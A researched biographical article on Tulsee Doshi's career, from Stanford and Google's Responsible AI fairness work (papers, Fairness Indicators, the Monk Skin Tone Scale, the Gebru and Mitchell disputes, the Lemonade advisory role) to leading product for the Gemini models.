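# The career of Tulsee Doshi, from Stanford to Responsible AI and Gemini at Google

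## Education, early jobs and job titles in the public record

Tulsee Doshi is a product manager at Google DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory. She heads product for Gemini, Google's main family of general-purpose AI models, which run the Gemini app and many other Google products. Before that she spent about five years as head of product for Responsible AI, Google's name for its work on making AI products fair, safe, explainable and accountable. Her task in that job was to get product teams across Google to build AI that worked well for everyone.

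A product manager decides what a product should do and in what order a team builds it, working with engineers, researchers, designers and lawyers. Doshi's product is the model itself. Google describes her job as leading the roadmap and product strategy for its foundational language model in *Tulsee Doshi*, her author biography on its blog. Her job does not include the Gemini app, which Google's *The AI opportunity* calls the "direct consumer interface" to the models. In the speaker biographies Google (2025) published for I/O, its annual developer conference, Josh Woodward, a vice president, led the app and Doshi headed product for the model.

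### Stanford and Apple

Doshi has two degrees from Stanford University, a BS in Symbolic Systems, which combines computer science, psychology, philosophy and linguistics, and an MS in Computer Science. O'Reilly's *Tulsee Doshi* (2019), a speaker biography for a conference that October, lists both degrees, and Google lists the same two today. Neither source includes a graduation year, and no other reliable biography does either.

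Doshi describes those years in *Meet the Googlers working to ensure tech is for everyone*, an undated interview on Google's blog with her and two colleagues, Tiffany Deng and Timnit Gebru. She arrived at college interested in mathematics but unsure what to study, and soon took classes in computer science. She often felt a "disconnect" between her courses and the people the work would help. After classes in child psychology and the philosophy of AI, she decided to look for a role that combined her technical skills with a focus on people. She gave this account in hindsight, on her employer's blog, to explain why she works on fairness, so it may be tidier than the years it covers, but the mix of courses fits her degree.

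Google's biographies of Doshi don't mention Apple. Product School's *Tulsee Doshi*, an undated instructor profile, describes her as "Formerly at YouTube & Apple". In *Who is Tulsee Doshi?*, a profile for the website SheThePeople, Manvikar wrote that the Apple job was an internship in the product and operations teams. According to Manvikar, Doshi used machine learning there to research better store features and worked on a strategy for recommendations and search. Both profiles name Apple as an employer, but only Manvikar's describes her work there, and it contains serious errors elsewhere. There is no date for the internship.

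### From intern to fairness lead

Doshi started at Google as an intern in the Associate Product Manager (APM) program, the company's entry route for new product managers. The source is an episode description from People of AI (2023), a podcast on which she discussed her path from that internship to Responsible AI. The description doesn't include the year of the internship or the year she became a permanent employee.

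She then worked on the YouTube recommendations team. O'Reilly and Product School both place this job before her fairness work but give no dates. Manvikar, however, says Doshi worked for YouTube on inclusive machine learning and on diversity in the app's recommendations. Fairness may already have been part of the YouTube job, or Manvikar may have combined that job with later fairness projects that involved YouTube. The official biographies give the job only one sentence each, so they don't settle the question.

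The years of Doshi's degrees and early jobs are missing, but they can be bounded. By October 2019 she was already product lead for Google's machine learning fairness effort, according to O'Reilly, so both degrees, the APM internship and the YouTube job came before that month. (Machine learning fairness is the study and practice of finding and reducing differences in how well a learned system serves different groups of people.) Forbes also put her on its 30 Under 30 list for 2022, released on 1 December 2021, according to NRI Vision's *Six Indian Americans Named in Forbes’ 30 Under 30 List*. Someone under thirty at that point who finished a bachelor's degree at the usual age would have done so in about 2014 or later. If that holds for Doshi, she went from graduation to a company-wide product role in roughly five years at most. This estimate is inferred from the list's age limit and would be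 wrong if she graduated early.

### Dating the move to Gemini

On 4 December 2023, the People of AI podcast still introduced Doshi as head of product for Responsible AI and Human-Centered Technology. In May 2025, Google described her as working on Gemini after "5 years" in the earlier post. This places her move within a period of about seventeen months.

Doshi's earliest Gemini title on record is "Gemini model product lead", from *Behind the Scenes of Gemini 2.0*, an episode of the podcast Google AI: Release Notes in which she joins the host, Logan Kilpatrick, to introduce that version of the model. The episode page has no date. But according to Semafor's *Google Gemini is shaking up its AI leadership ranks*, from early April 2025, Google had released Gemini 2.5 the week before, and an episode introducing 2.0 would have made little sense after that. So she probably had a Gemini title by late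 March 2025 at the latest.

The "5 years" is slightly more helpful for dating the move. Doshi was leading product work on fairness by October 2019, so five years from the start of that job would have ended by October 2024. But "5 years" is surely a round number, and Google may have counted only from when she became head of product for Responsible AI, a title that O'Reilly did not use in 2019. A move during 2024 fits this evidence best, but the month is unknown.

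### Senior director or vice president?

Doshi's current rank is unclear because public sources give different titles. The journalist Mark Sullivan, who interviewed her in May 2026 during the week of I/O, twice called her DeepMind's "product VP" in Fast Company Middle East's *Google DeepMind’s Tulsee Doshi says AI’s next phase depends on user trust* (2026). The host of The Cognitive Revolution introduced her as senior director and head of product for Gemini models in *The Model Eats the Scaffolding*, recorded on 15 May, just before I/O. AI Inside's *Google DeepMind's Tulsee Doshi* (2026) gave her the same title that January, and Google's own author page still listed her as a senior director in late November 2026.

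More sources call Doshi a senior director than a vice president, but her author page is weak evidence of her current title. It repeats almost word for word the biography that Google gave the press in May 2025. Almost the only changes in eighteen months are that "Sr" and "5" have been written out, so she could have been promoted without the page being updated. Podcast hosts also copy old biographies. Still, Sullivan most likely used "VP" loosely, because it's unlikely that all the other introductions were out of date. Senior director is the safer title until Google itself calls her a vice president. Nobody disputes that she runs product for the Gemini models.

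Google knows which posts Doshi has held and has little reason to misstate them in a press kit, so a dated copy of its biography of her is solid proof of her title at that time. But Google also chooses what to include. Its May 2025 biography of Doshi leaves out YouTube and the APM program, though the same set of biographies mentions the APM program for another product manager, Nishtha Bhatia. When Google writes that Doshi spent her Responsible AI years "developing more equitable, safe, and trustworthy products", it is praising its own products without offering any measurement. Readers also can't learn from the biography how much of a team's result was due to her, which arguments she lost, or why she changed jobs.

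Speakers and their employers usually supply conference biographies, so these biographies provide little independent confirmation. Doshi's look like successive edits of one text, which makes the four cited here closer to one source than to four. O'Reilly's 2019 biography said she led Google-wide resources and best practices for "more inclusive and diverse products". Product School's undated profile has "inclusive, diverse, and ethical". DataEthics4All's *Building Responsible & Inclusive Products* (2021), a talk at an online conference, has only "inclusive & ethical", and People of AI used nearly the same sentence two years later. The wording suggests that the Product School profile dates from between 2019 and 2021.

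### Thirty launches and two honours

Manvikar's statement that Doshi launched more than 30 AI-based products "during her time at Stanford University" is almost certainly a garbled sentence about Google. It would be an astonishing record for a student, and no official biography contains anything like it. NRI Vision's summary of the Forbes entry mentions her AI studies at Stanford and then her move to Google, "where she's spearheaded the launch of more than 30 products" meant to improve the safety and inclusiveness of its AI. Reading "where" as a reference to Stanford produces Manvikar's version, which also uses the verb "spearheaded". The American Bazaar also connects the 30 products with Google, as does Analytics India Magazine's *Interview with Tulsee Doshi, Google Head of Product*, which has "over 30 launches across Google teams". Manvikar's own article later mentions over two dozen launches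 in Google products as though these were a separate achievement.

The corrected figure is still uncertain. Analytics India Magazine describes launches that made Google's products more inclusive, and such a launch can be a change to an existing product, while "more than 30 products" suggests something bigger. None of these outlets lists the thirty or explains what counted as leading one.

NRI Vision and The American Bazaar both place Doshi in the Consumer Technology category of Forbes's 2022 list, which honoured 600 people across all categories. Manvikar has "Science, Consumer Technology", probably because reports on the list covered Indian Americans in both categories together. Analytics India Magazine reports what Forbes wrote about her job more exactly than NRI Vision does. In its account, she and Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering, brought more than 100 AI researchers and engineers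 into a single internal organisation, for which Doshi leads "prioritisation, alignment, and product landings". This is the product side of the organisation, as one would expect of a head of product working beside a vice president of engineering. NRI Vision's shorter summary says that the two established the organisation and that Doshi "now leads" it, which makes her sound like the manager of all its researchers.

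The other honour is much harder to trace. Google's biographies call Doshi "one of the top women in AI Ethics" but don't name an awarding body. The phrase was already in her 2021 biography for DataEthics4All. The host there inflated it to one of the "top 10" women when introducing her, and the organisers then printed the host's version on the event page as a quotation from Doshi.

The source may be the annual list "100 Brilliant Women in AI Ethics", though it doesn't match the phrase well. A committee selects the women from nominations, and Women in AI Ethics, the project that now runs the list, states that it does not rank them. Doshi is not among the hundred women in the first edition, which Lighthouse3, a research and advisory firm, published in 2018. She is also not in the 2022 edition, which named a hundred women and twenty "rising stars", but that edition came out in December 2021, probably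 too late to explain the wording. She may have appeared in an edition between those two. Even then, "top" would be somebody's interpretation of an unranked list of a hundred, and "top 10" would have no basis. Google was still using the phrase in November 2026, without saying whose judgement it was.

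## Research papers and product launches in fairness and Responsible AI

Doshi's name is on two research papers and three Google announcements from 2018 to 2022. They give much more detail than her biographies about what making products "more equitable" meant in practice. She worked on all of them with other people, sometimes in a large team, so her own contribution is hard to separate from theirs.

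### Inclusive Images

In September 2018, Google challenged outside researchers to build image classifiers that would work in parts of the world the training photos barely covered. Doshi, then a product manager at Google AI, announced the contest in *Introducing the Inclusive Images Competition* (2018). More than a year later, O'Reilly's biography listed her as the fairness lead.

The problem came from Open Images, a large public collection of labelled photos that researchers often used to train classifiers. Most of the photos were from North America and Europe. Doshi's post included wedding photographs from several cultures, and a standard classifier trained on Open Images did not apply wedding labels to them properly. Entrants still had to train on Open Images, but Google scored their models on two sets of photos contributed by volunteers around the world and kept the geographic mix of each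 set secret. Entrants therefore needed a method that coped with skewed data, rather than just better data.

Entries closed on 5 November, and the organisers presented the results at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, that year. As Doshi's post had promised, Google also released more of the volunteers' photos. Google Research's *Adding Diversity to Images with Open Images Extended* introduced the dataset, and Doshi is among the people thanked there. *The Inclusive Images Competition* (Sculley, Ivanov and colleagues, 2019), a book chapter about the contest, has eight authors, and Doshi is not one of them. In her post, she credits fifteen other people. She was clearly part of the team and spoke for it, but nothing shows that she designed the contest.

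### Wrongful penalties in a Google product

The first of the two papers, *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues, 2019), studies a live Google system that penalises users. A classifier predicts whether something breaks a product's rules, and Google then acts against what the classifier flags. Doshi is third of the nine authors. They don't name the product but compare the classifier's task to removing abusive comments.

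The false positive rate, meaning the share of acceptable items that the system penalises, was 5.3 times as high for one sensitive group of users as for everyone else, and 2.18 times as high for a second group. Part of the difference came from borderline cases. When the team compared users on one demographic trait, the sensitive group had relatively more items that human reviewers seemed unsure about. The team therefore proposed comparing items with similar average reviewer scores, a measure they called conditional equality. The ratios they then report, apparently after this adjustment, start at 2.62 and 1.76.

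Replacing the simple original model with a small neural network cut the first group's ratio to 1.44. The team then added a penalty during training whenever the model's predictions for acceptable items correlated with group membership, and the ratio fell to 1.05. Another technique, adversarial training, did about as well (1.04) but made the model harder to train reliably.

The second group's ratio fell to 1.11, but its false positive rate did not. The gap narrowed because the system wrongly penalised more people outside the group. Beutel and colleagues acknowledge the problem and call for work that improves accuracy as well as closing gaps. They also assume that the human reviewers are unbiased, which they could not check.

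### Pairwise fairness

A recommender system selects a few items from a very large stock and ranks them for each user. In *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons*, Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019) asked how to tell whether such a system ranks one group's items too low. If a social network ranked a demographic group's posts too low, fewer people would see them. Doshi is again the third author, this time of eleven.

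Ordinary click records are a poor guide to what users want, because people tend to click whatever is near the top and can't click items they were never shown. So the team ran an experiment on a small percentage of real requests. The system took two random items from those it had retrieved as relevant and showed them in second and third place, in random order. When a user clicked one of them, the team learned which one they preferred. The ranking model's pairwise accuracy is the share of these pairs in which it gives the clicked item the higher score.

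In an invented example, users click an item from group A in 100 pairs and an item from group B in another 100. The model ranks the clicked item higher in 80 of the first 100 pairs but only 65 of the second 100. The gap is 15 percentage points, and people who want group B's items are less likely to find them near the top. Beutel and colleagues report such gaps as ratios. Since 80 divided by 65 is about 1.23, they would say group A has a 23% advantage.

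The full definition also accounts for what users do after clicking, such as how long they stay, because counting only clicks would favor clickbait. A model has pairwise fairness if, at every level of engagement, a clicked item is equally likely to rank above an unclicked one regardless of the clicked item's group.

That overall figure can hide a serious fault. Suppose each group has three items. In one case, the model ranks A2, A3 and B1 above A1, which the user clicks. In another, it ranks A1, A2 and A3 above B1, which the user clicks. The accuracy is the same in both cases, because the clicked item ranks above two of the other five. But in the second case the model has ranked all of group A above all of group B, even though the user wanted something from B. The team therefore also measured accuracy separately for pairs from the same group and pairs from different groups.

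They proved that two common checks can also miss this fault. For example, a model could give every item the average click rate of its group. Its predictions would be right on average for both groups, and under some conditions its squared error would be equal for both, but it would still rank every item from the more popular group above every item from the other.

To reduce the gap, the team changed what the model optimises in training:

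total loss = ordinary prediction error + |correlation between M and G|

For each pair, M is the model's score for the clicked item minus its score for the unclicked one. G is 1 if only the clicked item belongs to the sensitive group, and −1 if only the unclicked item does. In the invented example, M would usually be larger when the clicked item came from group A, so M and G would be correlated and the loss would increase. Training then pushes the model towards scores that identify the preferred item equally well for both groups. The penalty is based on scores instead of the 15-point gap itself because the number of correct rankings changes in jumps, which ordinary training methods can't optimize directly. The penalty therefore doesn't guarantee pairwise fairness, as the paper acknowledges.

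The team tested the method on a large, live recommender system. The sensitive group made up about 0.2% of all items. The team used half of the random pairs for the training penalty and the other half for evaluation. The table shows the advantage of all other items over the sensitive group.

| Pairs compared | Original model | Model trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 8.3% | 2.5% |
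| Both items from the same group | 14.9% | 16.7% |
| Items from different groups | 35.6% | 2.6% |

The gap the team had set out to close fell from 35.6% to 2.6%. The same-group gap barely changed, as they expected. They traced much of it to similarities among the small group's items, and it disappeared when they removed very similar pairs.

The improvement came with lower accuracy for items outside the group. The original model had ranked the group's items higher about as often as users preferred them, while the new one did so noticeably more often. That is favouritism if fairness means matching average demand, but a correction if it means serving people with minority tastes equally well. Beutel and colleagues choose the second definition and call the trade-off reasonable. They found no overall change in engagement in most live tests, but the group was so small that it would hardly have affected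 the overall figure either way.

The paper doesn't name the product or the group, or report absolute accuracy, so outsiders can't check the result. It also assumes that the earlier stage, which retrieves the relevant items, is fair. YouTube is an obvious guess for the product, given Doshi's previous job. The paper doesn't establish whether Google kept the new model. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still cites the method.

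Neither paper lists individual contributions. As a product manager, Doshi is more likely to have helped choose the harms and practical constraints to consider than to have written the proofs, but this is an inference from her job title.

### Fairness Indicators

Each of the two papers required a team of specialists to examine one system. Fairness Indicators was an attempt to make measurement routine. Xu and Doshi (2019) introduced it that December in *Fairness Indicators* as a set of free tools for TensorFlow, Google's open-source machine learning software. Google had released the beta version at a conference in October, where Doshi and Greer taught developers to use it (*Build more inclusive TensorFlow pipelines with fairness indicators*).

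A model can perform very well on average and still fail a small group badly. Developers divide their test data into groups, and Fairness Indicators calculates error rates for each group, with confidence intervals to help separate real differences from noise. It repeats the calculation at several thresholds, since a comment filter that removes anything scoring above 0.5 may treat groups differently from one that removes anything above 0.8. Developers can click on a bar in the chart to see the examples behind it. In the accompanying case study, developers looked for comments mentioning gender identity that a model had wrongly marked as toxic.

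The release included the code, guidance on choosing groups and measures, and worked examples. Developers could also use the tool's results in model cards, which are published with a model and describe its intended uses, test results, limits and safety evaluations. Xu and Doshi cautioned that good results for every group do not necessarily prove that a system is fair.

They named a core team of ten people. Doshi also co-wrote the demonstration paper *Fairness Indicators Demo* (Xu, Greer and colleagues, 2020) with three others. It is the clearest example of product work in her published record.

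The last recorded code change to the tool's repository, TensorFlow's *fairness-indicators*, was in April 2025. The repository has 349 stars, which work like bookmarks, a modest number for a Google project. Xu and Doshi had also planned software for fixing the problems that developers found. Google did release such a library, TensorFlow's *model-remediation*, but it is now archived, with no code changes since March 2023.

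### Gebru, Mitchell and the group under Marian Croak

Some people who helped with these projects later left Google in or after a bitter dispute about its ethics research. Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's Ethical AI research team with Timnit Gebru, had commented on the paper about wrongful penalties and contributed to Fairness Indicators. Alex Hanna was on the core team of Fairness Indicators. Gebru had appeared with Doshi in the Google blog interview about their work.

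Gebru left Google in December 2020 after a conflict over a research paper critical of the company's AI technology. According to Grant and Bass (2021) in *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn*, Google executives had demanded that she retract the paper or remove the Google authors' names. Gebru said Google fired her by email, while Google said it had accepted her resignation.

Mitchell publicly criticised Google's treatment of Gebru and used automated software to search emails for evidence of discrimination against her. Google locked Mitchell out of its network and dismissed her on 19 February 2021. According to Kahn (2021) in *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*, Google said she had broken its conduct and security rules by removing confidential documents and other employees' private data. Her union had said it was worried that Google was retaliating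 against her. On the day of her dismissal, Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, apologised to staff for how he had handled Gebru's departure, according to The National's *Google fires another AI researcher despite outcry of staff*.

The day before it dismissed Mitchell, Google put its ethics and fairness researchers under Marian Croak, the vice president of engineering whom Forbes later credited alongside Doshi. Croak's new centre included the Ethical AI team, people working on fairness in vision and language, and engineers building fairness tools. In a Google interview, *Marian Croak’s vision for responsible AI at Google* (Hejazi Moghadam, 2021), Croak said she wanted "more diplomatic" conversations in a field that couldn't agree on whose definition of fairness to use.

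Doshi led product in this organisation. Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team, Google is light* (2022) quotes her on the reorganisation but not on either departure. She said five or six teams had become one, with shared goals and more visibility to senior management. As a practical example, she gave a plan to produce model cards more automatically across Google.

### The critics' case and Google's reply

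Former members of the Ethical AI team thought that under the new structure, in-house ethics researchers could still advise but would have to give way when their advice or findings threatened the business. Hanna and the engineer Dylan Baker had left in February 2022 for the research institute that Gebru founded. Baker told Tech Brew that product teams had little incentive to change anything for ethical reasons, and that Google could still fire the whole ethics group "tomorrow". Hanna described the approval process for publishing research as arduous and arbitrary.

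Blake Lemoine gave the most specific evidence. He was still in Croak's organisation but had just said that Google had put him on leave. He said that no other part of Google had to submit its products to his group for ethics review, so the group had to persuade product teams that ethics would make their products better, and teams it failed to persuade carried on without it. But he also thought Google was heading in the right direction, and said that YouTube and Safe Search did ask for reviews.

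Google replied that it was growing its Responsible AI teams and increasing its investment, but it would not give figures, even though Croak had announced in May 2021 that Google would double its ethics research staff to 200. Hanna said this "definitely hasn't happened". In *Lift as you lead*, Jana (March 2022) counted more than 200 people in Croak's group and a separate governance team combined, so it is unclear whether Croak's group alone had reached the target. Google had not promised to reach it within a year.

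Doshi (2023) later gave the fullest defence under her name in *Written statement of Tulsee Doshi, Google*. She told a US Senate forum that Google had a "repeatable ethics review process" and applied it to generative AI. Before releasing Bard, its chatbot at the time, Google had hundreds of employees try to make it break the rules. It also restricted the chatbot's use of "I" after tests showed that people might mistake it for a human.

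This doesn't necessarily contradict Lemoine. Governance belonged to the other team that Jana counted, so Google could have had a company-wide review while Croak's researchers had no power to impose one. But Doshi's examples show Google making a product safer before launch. She doesn't mention a launch that Google cancelled or a profitable feature that it gave up, which would answer the critics.

### The Monk Skin Tone Scale

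The best evidence that the group could change products is Google's adoption of a new ten-colour skin tone scale by Ellis Monk, a Harvard sociologist. In May 2022, Doshi (2022) announced in *Improving skin tone representation across Google* that the company would use the scale to check how well its products worked for people with different skin tones. The website Mixed Race Studies reprinted the opening of the post under her byline, and PetaPixel's *Google is Further Improving Skin Tone Representation Across its Products* (2022) also attributes the post's words to her.

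Computer vision systems often work less well on darker skin, a problem that Gebru's research helped expose. To test for it, a company has to sort photos by skin tone, and the industry mostly used the Fitzpatrick scale, which a dermatologist devised in 1975 to classify how skin reacts to ultraviolet light. Even in its expanded form, only two of its six shades are for brown and Black skin, so a model could pass a test on "dark" skin without being tested on many of the people that label covers.

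Monk chose ten shades because people struggle to use a longer scale consistently. In *Which Skin Tone Measures are the Most Inclusive*, Monk and Eyee (2024) surveyed 2,214 people in the United States. Respondents rated the Fitzpatrick scale as less inclusive than Monk's and felt about as well represented by Monk's ten shades as by a cosmetics brand's forty. Doshi had told Axios that Monk's scale is "much more representative" (*Google adopts more inclusive skin tone model*, 2022). The survey results fit her remark, but the survey did not test whether the scale made any product more accurate.

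Google made the scale free for anyone to use. It also used the scale to evaluate face detection, add a skin tone filter to image searches about makeup, and test new photo filters. Doshi announced all this as head of product for Responsible AI, but Monk created the scale. Google's *A closer look at the research to help AI see more skin* credits the work inside the company to a team that included the social psychologist Courtney Heldreth, the engineer Susanna Ricco and the product manager Xango Eyeé, and does not mention Doshi.

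The scale has since spread well beyond Google. In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration named it in draft guidance for testing pulse oximeters, which can overestimate the blood oxygen of patients with dark skin. Simon's *Lives saved by sociologist’s fix for skin tone bias* describes a 2026 study that used the scale to test 34 of these devices and found that only one met the criteria the agency was expected to set. Simon was writing for Monk's own university, and some research is less favourable. Shofi (2025) reports that, in a comparison of methods on 789 people, scales that rely on human judgement had important limitations. Different methods put different proportions of the same people in the "dark" category, so a study can look more diverse than it is.

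The project also fits Lemoine's account of how the group got things done. A camera or search engine that works for more people is a better product with more potential customers, so Google had little reason to resist. Monk made a similar point in the Associated Press' *Tech Industry Tried Reducing AI Bias* (2025), after Republicans in Congress had begun investigating technology companies' work on AI bias. He wasn't worried about the scale, which was already in dozens of products, and he called Google's wish to serve the whole world "kind of DEI-immune". But he thought funding for similar projects in the future could "absolutely" fall when the political mood changed and companies rushed to get products to market.

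## Teaching, advising and interviews on AI ethics

From 2019 to 2023, Doshi also explained AI fairness to people outside Google, including developers, product managers and podcast listeners, and advised an insurance company on it. Her talks are often more informative than her launch posts because in them she describes the alternatives a team considered. Her interviews include more of her own opinions, but most were with friendly hosts.

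### Google I/O 2019

In 2019 Doshi presented a session on fairness at Google I/O with Jacqueline Pan, the lead program manager for that work. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Research summary* (2020) confirms the speakers and the event, and the language-learning site VoiceTube has a transcript.

Doshi's first example was Quick, Draw!, a game in which a model guesses what players are drawing. Google hoped that players around the world would supply varied pictures. But most of the shoes they drew were similar, so the model failed to recognise other kinds.

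She spent longer on Perspective, a tool that scores how likely people are to find a comment toxic. A user had discovered that "I am straight" scored 0.04 and "I am gay" scored 0.86. One possible fix was to replace every identity word with a neutral tag before the sentence reached the model. The model could then no longer treat groups differently, but it would also miss identity words used as insults.

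The team mostly added training examples instead. It wrote harmless sentences that mentioned identities, and it collected positive comments from people in many countries. By the sixth version of the model, error rates differed much less between groups. Doshi warned that the team had measured this on short, artificial sentences, and that real comments would be harder.

### What "instructor" meant at Product School

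Product School, a company that sells online training in product management, lists Doshi as an "instructor". According to its *Course Catalog* (2023), the company has no accreditation recognised by the US Department of Education, and its courses carry no academic credit. At the time, it offered two part-time courses, each with 30 hours of teaching over six weeks, and its instructors were working professionals with at least three years' experience.

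Doshi's profile doesn't list a course. She also appears in Product School's *Featured Instructors*, a list for its home page, but not among the nearly fifty faculty members in the 2023 catalogue. The only session on record is a livestreamed talk, with Doshi as the speaker. Gary's Guide, an events site, advertised it as an introduction to machine learning fairness, with case studies that product managers could use.

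"Instructor" therefore probably meant that she gave a guest talk. Her profile seems to be at least two years older than the catalogue, so she could have taught a course before 2023, but nothing shows that she did.

### The engineer's vacation

Doshi gave her most detailed talk at AI DIET World, an online business conference, in October 2021. The machine-made transcript in DataEthics4All's *Building Responsible & Inclusive Products* (2021) is poor, with "Gmail" transcribed as "female" at one point, but her argument is clear enough.

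One of her examples was Smart Reply, a Gmail feature that suggests three short answers to an incoming email. If a colleague wrote to ask whether your engineer took a vacation, Smart Reply would suggest an answer that referred to the engineer as a man.

The team removed every gendered suggestion and kept only generic ones, rather than build a more accurate model. Nothing in that email reveals the engineer's gender, so a better model could only have improved its guesses, for instance by using the fact that most engineers are men. Doshi said the team wasn't comfortable with guessing, even if the guesses improved, because it did not want to perpetuate a binary idea of gender.

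Google Translate had a similar problem and solved it differently. The English sentence "Casey is my friend" doesn't give Casey's gender, but Spanish requires a choice between "amigo" and "amiga". Translate now shows both and lets the user choose. Doshi didn't explain why Smart Reply couldn't do the same, but two versions of one answer would have taken up two of its three slots. Translate's solution is incomplete by her own standard, since she pointed out that Casey might be non-binary.

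The change removed some useful suggestions from Gmail. A user who knows that the engineer is a woman can't tap a reply containing "she" and has to type it or send something blander. That seems a small loss, because typing a pronoun takes a second and sending the wrong one can offend. However, Doshi gave no figures for how often the old suggestions were wrong or how many good ones disappeared. She made clear that the change also left the model's association between engineers and men in place. It was one of two fixes, among her three examples, that did not alter the model.

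Her third example, the Nest Hub Max, did need a better model. This home display has a camera and has to recognise its owner's face, a task with a right answer. The team collected more training data and tested the system across skin tones, perceived genders and combinations of the two.

### From research to launch reviews

Doshi also described Google's attempts to use its fairness research more widely. Teams applied adversarial training, one of the techniques in her 2019 paper on wrongful penalties, to several content classifiers, but it was unstable and made some products perform worse overall. Researchers then developed MinDiff, another training penalty for differences between groups. Google released it as a TensorFlow library, with guidance on when not to use it.

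She then outlined how Google reviewed new launches. Reviewers identified which of the company's AI principles applied, looked at precedents and consulted internal experts on privacy, security and fairness. They ran tests, sometimes asked outside advisers, and could approve or block a launch, though she again gave no example of a blocked one. Her account was more detailed than the one she gave the Senate forum two years later.

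An audience member objected that a shared vocabulary of principles doesn't help if the terms are ambiguous. Doshi agreed, and said Google was adding case studies and training to clarify what it meant by words such as "fairness".

### Real Tone

Google had launched Real Tone the day before Doshi's talk. It is a set of changes to the cameras in Google's Pixel phones that makes photographs of people with darker skin more accurate. Doshi said it had required better face detection, white balance and exposure. Photographers known for their pictures of people of colour told the engineers where the camera was failing.

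In 2022, when Lemonade asked Doshi for a success story from her own career, she chose Real Tone. She said "the team" had brought in photographers, cinematographers and directors, collected large and representative datasets, and then improved one feature after another, but she claimed no part in the work herself. Her job was to support such work across Google, so she may well have contributed, but her account is not evidence that she led it. She also gave no test results, so her account is better evidence of how she thought teams should work than of how much the photos improved.

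### Lemonade and its customers' videos

Lemonade, which published that interview, is an insurer that sells mainly through an app and relies heavily on AI. Doshi was its AI Ethics and Fairness Advisor while she worked at Google.

On 24 May 2021, Lemonade boasted on Twitter that it collected about 1,600 "data points" on its users. It also said its AI examined the videos customers sent with their claims and could pick up "non-verbal cues" of fraud that traditional insurers missed. The company credited its AI with helping it pay out less in claims for each dollar of premiums.

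Many readers concluded that software was judging customers' honesty from their faces. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, sarcastically thanked the company for adding to his collection of "AI snake oil", according to Claims Journal's *Lemonade’s Tweet About AI-Driven Fraud Detection Sparks Public Relations Crisis* (2021). Vanian (2021) reported in *Insurance firm Lemonade backtracks on claims it uses A.I* that others compared the practice to phrenology, the discredited theory that bumps on the skull reveal character.

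Lemonade deleted the tweets and, two days after posting them, published a reply denying that it used emotion recognition or let AI reject claims (Lemonade, 2021). It said "non-verbal cues" was a bad name for face recognition, which it used to catch people making claims under several identities. Human investigators reviewed the claims that the system flagged.

If true, this answers the phrenology charge, but critics had other complaints. Caitlin Seeley George of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, said face recognition was bad at identifying Black people and women, so it might fail to match an honest customer to her own account. She also doubted that people always check what an algorithm flags, even when companies promise they will. Her comments are from Sara Morrison's report for the news site Recode, which Low (2021) reposted in *How AI-Powered Insurance Judges Customers Without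 Right of Appeal*. Lemonade did not answer Morrison's questions about whether the data points affected prices or decisions to refuse cover. Customers later brought a class action over the company's use of biometric data, according to Carlton Fields' *AI Insurance Company Faces Class Action for Use of Biometric Data*.

It is unclear whether Doshi was already advising Lemonade when it posted the tweets. The role is absent from her October 2019 biography for O'Reilly but appears in her October 2021 biography for DataEthics4All, so she could have started well before the tweets or up to five months after them.

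Lemonade's reply mentions "external AI Ethics Advisors", but the company may have added that line as late as January 2023, when it edited the page. The same paragraph advertises a podcast that did not exist until 2022. It would therefore be unfair to blame Doshi for the tweets, and there is no basis for crediting her with the company's retreat from them.

It is also unclear when the role ended. Lemonade still called her its adviser in September 2022, and no later dated source clearly shows her in the role. Google leaves it out of her current biography. There is no public account of what she advised Lemonade to change.

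### Benevolent Bots

Doshi and Daniel Schreiber, Lemonade's chief executive, hosted Benevolent Bots, the company's podcast on AI ethics and insurance. Lemonade's *Is AI Really More Effective Than Humans?* (2022) announced the first episode on 12 April, and its *Why Responsible AI Presents a “Beautiful Opportunity” for Business* (2022) announced the fifth on 22 September. The podcast's listing, Lemonade's *Benevolent Bots*, includes only a trailer and those five episodes.

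The first guest was Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had dismissed the year before. According to Lemonade's *Meg Mitchell joins to discuss*, the conversation covered fraud detection and face recognition, subjects that had embarrassed the company. Mitchell said machine learning was good at objective tasks, but that people, preferably a variety of them, were better at "intuiting something about a person". She also said that if insurers fully explain their decisions, honest customers can understand them, but fraudsters can learn how to beat the system.

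Schreiber's view of fairness deserved a challenge. He said on the podcast that insurers are meant to charge "like risks like amounts". In a 2019 blog post that Morrison quoted, he applied this idea to a hypothetical algorithm that charges people more for fire insurance if they light a lot of candles. Jews would pay more on average because of their religious customs, but Schreiber argued that this would not be unfair discrimination, because each customer would be paying more for lighting candles, not for being Jewish.

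Doshi's research started from a different concern, and the measures in her papers compare how a system treats different groups. A higher average price for Jews would therefore at least need investigating, even if the algorithm had no information about religion. A fairness adviser and an insurance executive ought to have this argument in public, but Lemonade's written highlights of the first episode include Schreiber's principle and no challenge to it from Doshi.

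Some of the other guests had commercial ties to the subject. Navrina Singh, the fifth guest, ran Credo AI, which sells tools for overseeing AI. She argued that responsible AI would "unlock more sales". Scott Fischer, an insurance lawyer and former New York regulator, appeared that June in Lemonade's *Time to Get Regulated* (2022). He joined Lemonade the same year and became its general counsel and head of government relations, according to J.D. Power's *Scott Fischer*.

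### Her views in 2022

Doshi's fullest statement of her opinions from this period is the interview in Lemonade's *What The Hell Is AI Ethics* (2023). She gave the interview in 2022, although Lemonade's website dates it to May 2023. In it, she says that Google launched Real Tone, which came out in October 2021, in "October of last year". Lemonade also linked to the interview from its post about the fifth podcast episode.

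Doshi argued that bias usually gets into technology unintentionally, because people design for themselves. As an example, she said that until 2011 women were 47% more likely to suffer significant injuries in a car accident because manufacturers had tested seat belts only on male dummies. (Pan had used the example more cautiously at I/O, saying only that there was no requirement for female dummies until 2011.) Doshi believed machine learning adds to the danger because a model learns from past behaviour and can repeat old patterns on a very large scale.

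She wanted people to keep the final say over important decisions. An AI system could suggest diagnoses to a doctor, for instance, but should not replace the doctor. She said that models make mistakes and their training data may not represent the whole world, while a doctor knows how symptoms vary between patients and can talk to them in person.

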